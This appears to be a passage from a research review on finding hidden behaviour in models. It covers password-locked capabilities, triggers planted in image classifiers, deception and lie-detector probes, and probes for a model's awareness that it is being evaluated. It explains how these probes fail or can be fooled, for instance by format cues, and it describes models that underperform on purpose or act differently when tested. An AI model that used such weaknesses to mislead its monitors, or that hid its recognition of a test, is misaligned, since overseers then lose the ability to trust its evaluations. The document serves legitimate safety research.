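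Researchers can also look for hidden behaviour without finding the input that triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) mentions earlier work on models that showed certain capabilities only when given a password. A little further training revealed those capabilities. A developer could learn this way that a model has hidden behaviour, but not which users might encounter it.

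### Planted flaws in image classifiers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on images. They planted 12 flaws in an image classifier by altering a small share of its training data, each set off by a different trigger. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as a wood-grain texture. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which made the classifier answer "cicada" about 31% of the time when it appeared in a photograph.

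Casper and colleagues used nine methods to make images meant to reveal the triggers, and kept each method's ten best images for each flaw. A hundred people per method then tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports 49% accuracy for the best method. If people who didn't recognize the trigger guessed at random, they recognized it only about 42% of the time.

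Images optimized for neurons inside the network were less useful than images optimized for the output "cicada". Casper and colleagues chose the ten neurons that contributed most to the wrong answer, but many of the resulting images showed things unrelated to the trigger. They think the network probably recognizes a trigger through several neurons together. If so, a direction that combines neurons might work better, but they didn't test one.

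The prior also made a large difference. Images for the output neuron were among the least helpful when the optimizer worked in Fourier space, but among the most helpful when it produced them through a small pattern-generating network. None of the methods helped people find the style triggers.

This was easier than a real audit, because the researchers already knew which wrong answer to investigate and the right trigger was among the options people saw. Planted flaws also tend to be unusually strong associations. Even so, these methods were more promising than tools that highlight the important parts of an existing picture. Casper and colleagues tested 16 such tools on pictures that contained a trigger, and most struggled to outperform a simple edge detector.

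The 2024 competition added a harder task. Teams had to name four secret triggers without a list of options, though they still knew which wrong answer each trigger made the model give. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five entries together got 15 of their 20 guesses right, and two of them found all four triggers.

For one of the two submissions, Yun's team trained an image generator to make patches that caused the wrong answer. The team also beat the earlier record of 49% on the original flaws. For the other submission, Nicolson generated no images, but used a model that links text and pictures to turn words into concept directions in the classifier's activations. Nicolson measured how much moving along each direction raised the score for the wrong answer, then looked for words whose directions had a larger effect on the altered classifier than on a normal one.

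Nicolson's success suggests that when a trigger is easy to name, testing many concept directions can work as well as optimizing a picture. But both winning entries used a normal classifier for comparison, and an auditor may not have a clean version of the model under investigation.

Tagade and Rumbelow, whose method was closest to ordinary feature visualization, found three of the four triggers. They noticed that maximizing the wrong answer's raw score tended to bring out the normal features of that class and hide the trigger. For example, an image optimized for "cicada" might show an insect but no fork. They switched to cosine similarity, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

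### Directions for deception

An auditor without examples of a particular hidden behaviour could optimize for a more general concept, such as deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common way to build such a direction. Researchers give the model a factual statement as its own answer, once after telling it to be honest and once after telling it to be dishonest. They then train a linear probe to predict which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of each answer so that the probe doesn't instead learn to detect whether the finished statement is true.

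Probes for deception often work poorly on new kinds of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 is chance). The probe reached 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, but only 0.606 on one about deliberate underperformance.

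Probes trained on the new datasets reached between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain the information, and the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars split the activations into 100 components and found that the ones this probe relied on most generalized poorly. An input optimized against the probe would therefore probably show features specific to the role-play scenarios rather than features they share with other deception.

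Yoo and Skapars also had a language model read the examples at either extreme of each component and judge which components represented deception in general. A probe limited to the best 19 reached 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only 0.662 on underperformance. Selecting components this way might give a better target for optimization, though they studied only one model and didn't test whether these components affect its behaviour.

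Some probes detect cues that usually accompany honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) presents three tests in which the truth conflicts with such a cue. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and write the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", has the wrong brackets, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows the formatting instruction. A probe that detects obedience instead of honesty would classify the correct answer as the lie. An optimizer could raise that probe's deception score just by breaking formatting rules.

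All eight existing probes that von Klinski and colleagues tried failed at least one of the three tests. One of the other two tests made the false answer more probable than the true one, and the other had the model play a character who believed something false. A new probe, trained partly on true answers that break instructions, passed all three, so better training data can stop probes from relying on some of these cues.

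A lie detector can score well overall and still miss most of the lies that a model tells without being instructed to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector had an overall AUROC of 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 70 billion. But at the threshold used in training, it flagged only 9% and 2%, respectively, of the lies that these models told without an instruction. The paper notes that these lies were subtle, so missing them isn't strong evidence that the detector is broken.

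*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the directions for these two kinds of lie in a Llama model. The cosine similarity between them was about 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, compared with 0.011 for unrelated directions. The two directions overlap substantially, but a prompt optimized for one could still exploit the part they don't share.

Luikham also found that the best token position for detecting deception differed from the best one for causing it. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could hardly tell whether the model was about to lie spontaneously (53% accuracy), yet directions from that position worked best for steering. A steering direction might therefore be better than the most accurate probe for finding prompts that cause lies. This resembles the way a concept's pattern can differ from the filter that detects it.

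Even a probe that passes all these tests needs further checks, because people or training can shape a model's activations so that they mislead a monitor.

### Directions for recognizing a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognizes them and behaves differently. Developers often look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

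A direction for test awareness could help if it tracked whether the model recognises a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a standard probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, then used a language model to rewrite ordinary requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the format.

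This is the clearest case of an input that changes a probe's score without containing the intended concept. An optimizer could raise the score the same way, by adding answer options to any question. When Devbunova trained the probe on both formats in both settings, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. The probe also correctly classified every conversational test prompt, but these were all opening lines from a dialogue dataset, so it may have learned to recognize the dataset.

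The layout could also be a real reason for a model to suspect a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol "§" to its answer when it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. When the model wasn't told whether it was being tested, it added the symbol to 90.8% of its answers to MMLU's exam-style multiple-choice questions, but never to its answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. When a system prompt described the HarmBench interaction as an evaluation, it added the symbol 94.3% of the time. A probe that responds to layout might therefore be partly right about when this model suspects a test.

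Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes and two other methods, and none was reliable. They had built all twelve on the original model to keep them from learning what the symbol meant, so changes during the later training may have made the symbol harder to predict. Still, a high score on one of these probes would be weak evidence that the model recognized a particular prompt as a test.

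*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap between detecting and causing test awareness. In six models, a test-awareness direction separated benchmark questions from ordinary prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a prompt's score along this direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested, with correlations below 0.19. In four of the six models, the best correlation was no higher than for random directions.

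Steering along the direction nevertheless made models mention tests more, raising the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The low correlations may partly reflect how rarely the models mentioned tests, since at least 93.9% of each model's answers were rated 0. The correlations also can't show whether a model recognized a test without mentioning it.

### Optimizing prompts against a test-awareness probe

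*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to make 371 role-play test prompts look more like ordinary use. Many of the prompts invited the model to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven new versions of each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that the probe rated most like ordinary use. This is a simple form of input optimization that needs no gradients and keeps the text fluent.

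The share of prompts that the probe classified as ordinary use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, compared with 15.1% after random rewriting. Xiong and colleagues then gave the original and rewritten prompts to six models. On average, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The researchers concluded that the models behaved differently because the prompts looked less like tests.

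Their examples suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the rewriting changed the task. In one original prompt, Claude plays an employee whose manager asks why a project is late, and it blames technical problems. In the rewritten version, a user who missed the deadline asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommends taking responsibility. A model could respond differently when playing a character with a reason to lie than when giving advice, even if it had no idea whether either prompt was a test.

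Larger increases in the probe's score tended to go with more changes from deceptive answers to honest ones or refusals. But turning a role-play into a request for advice could both raise the score and change the answers. A better control would use rewrites that also ask for advice but don't raise the score. The random rewrites can't serve as this control, because Xiong and colleagues used them only to check the probe's scores.

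The model by Donnelly and colleagues would allow a more direct experiment. Researchers could keep the task fixed, optimize the surrounding text against each test-awareness probe, and count how often "§" appears. If the probe's score rose but the symbol became no more common, the prompts would have affected only the probe. If both rose, researchers could remove one cue at a time to see which ones the model relies on. No one seems to have optimized prompts against deception directions in a similar way yet. Doing so would require a model whose lies researchers could identify without the probe.
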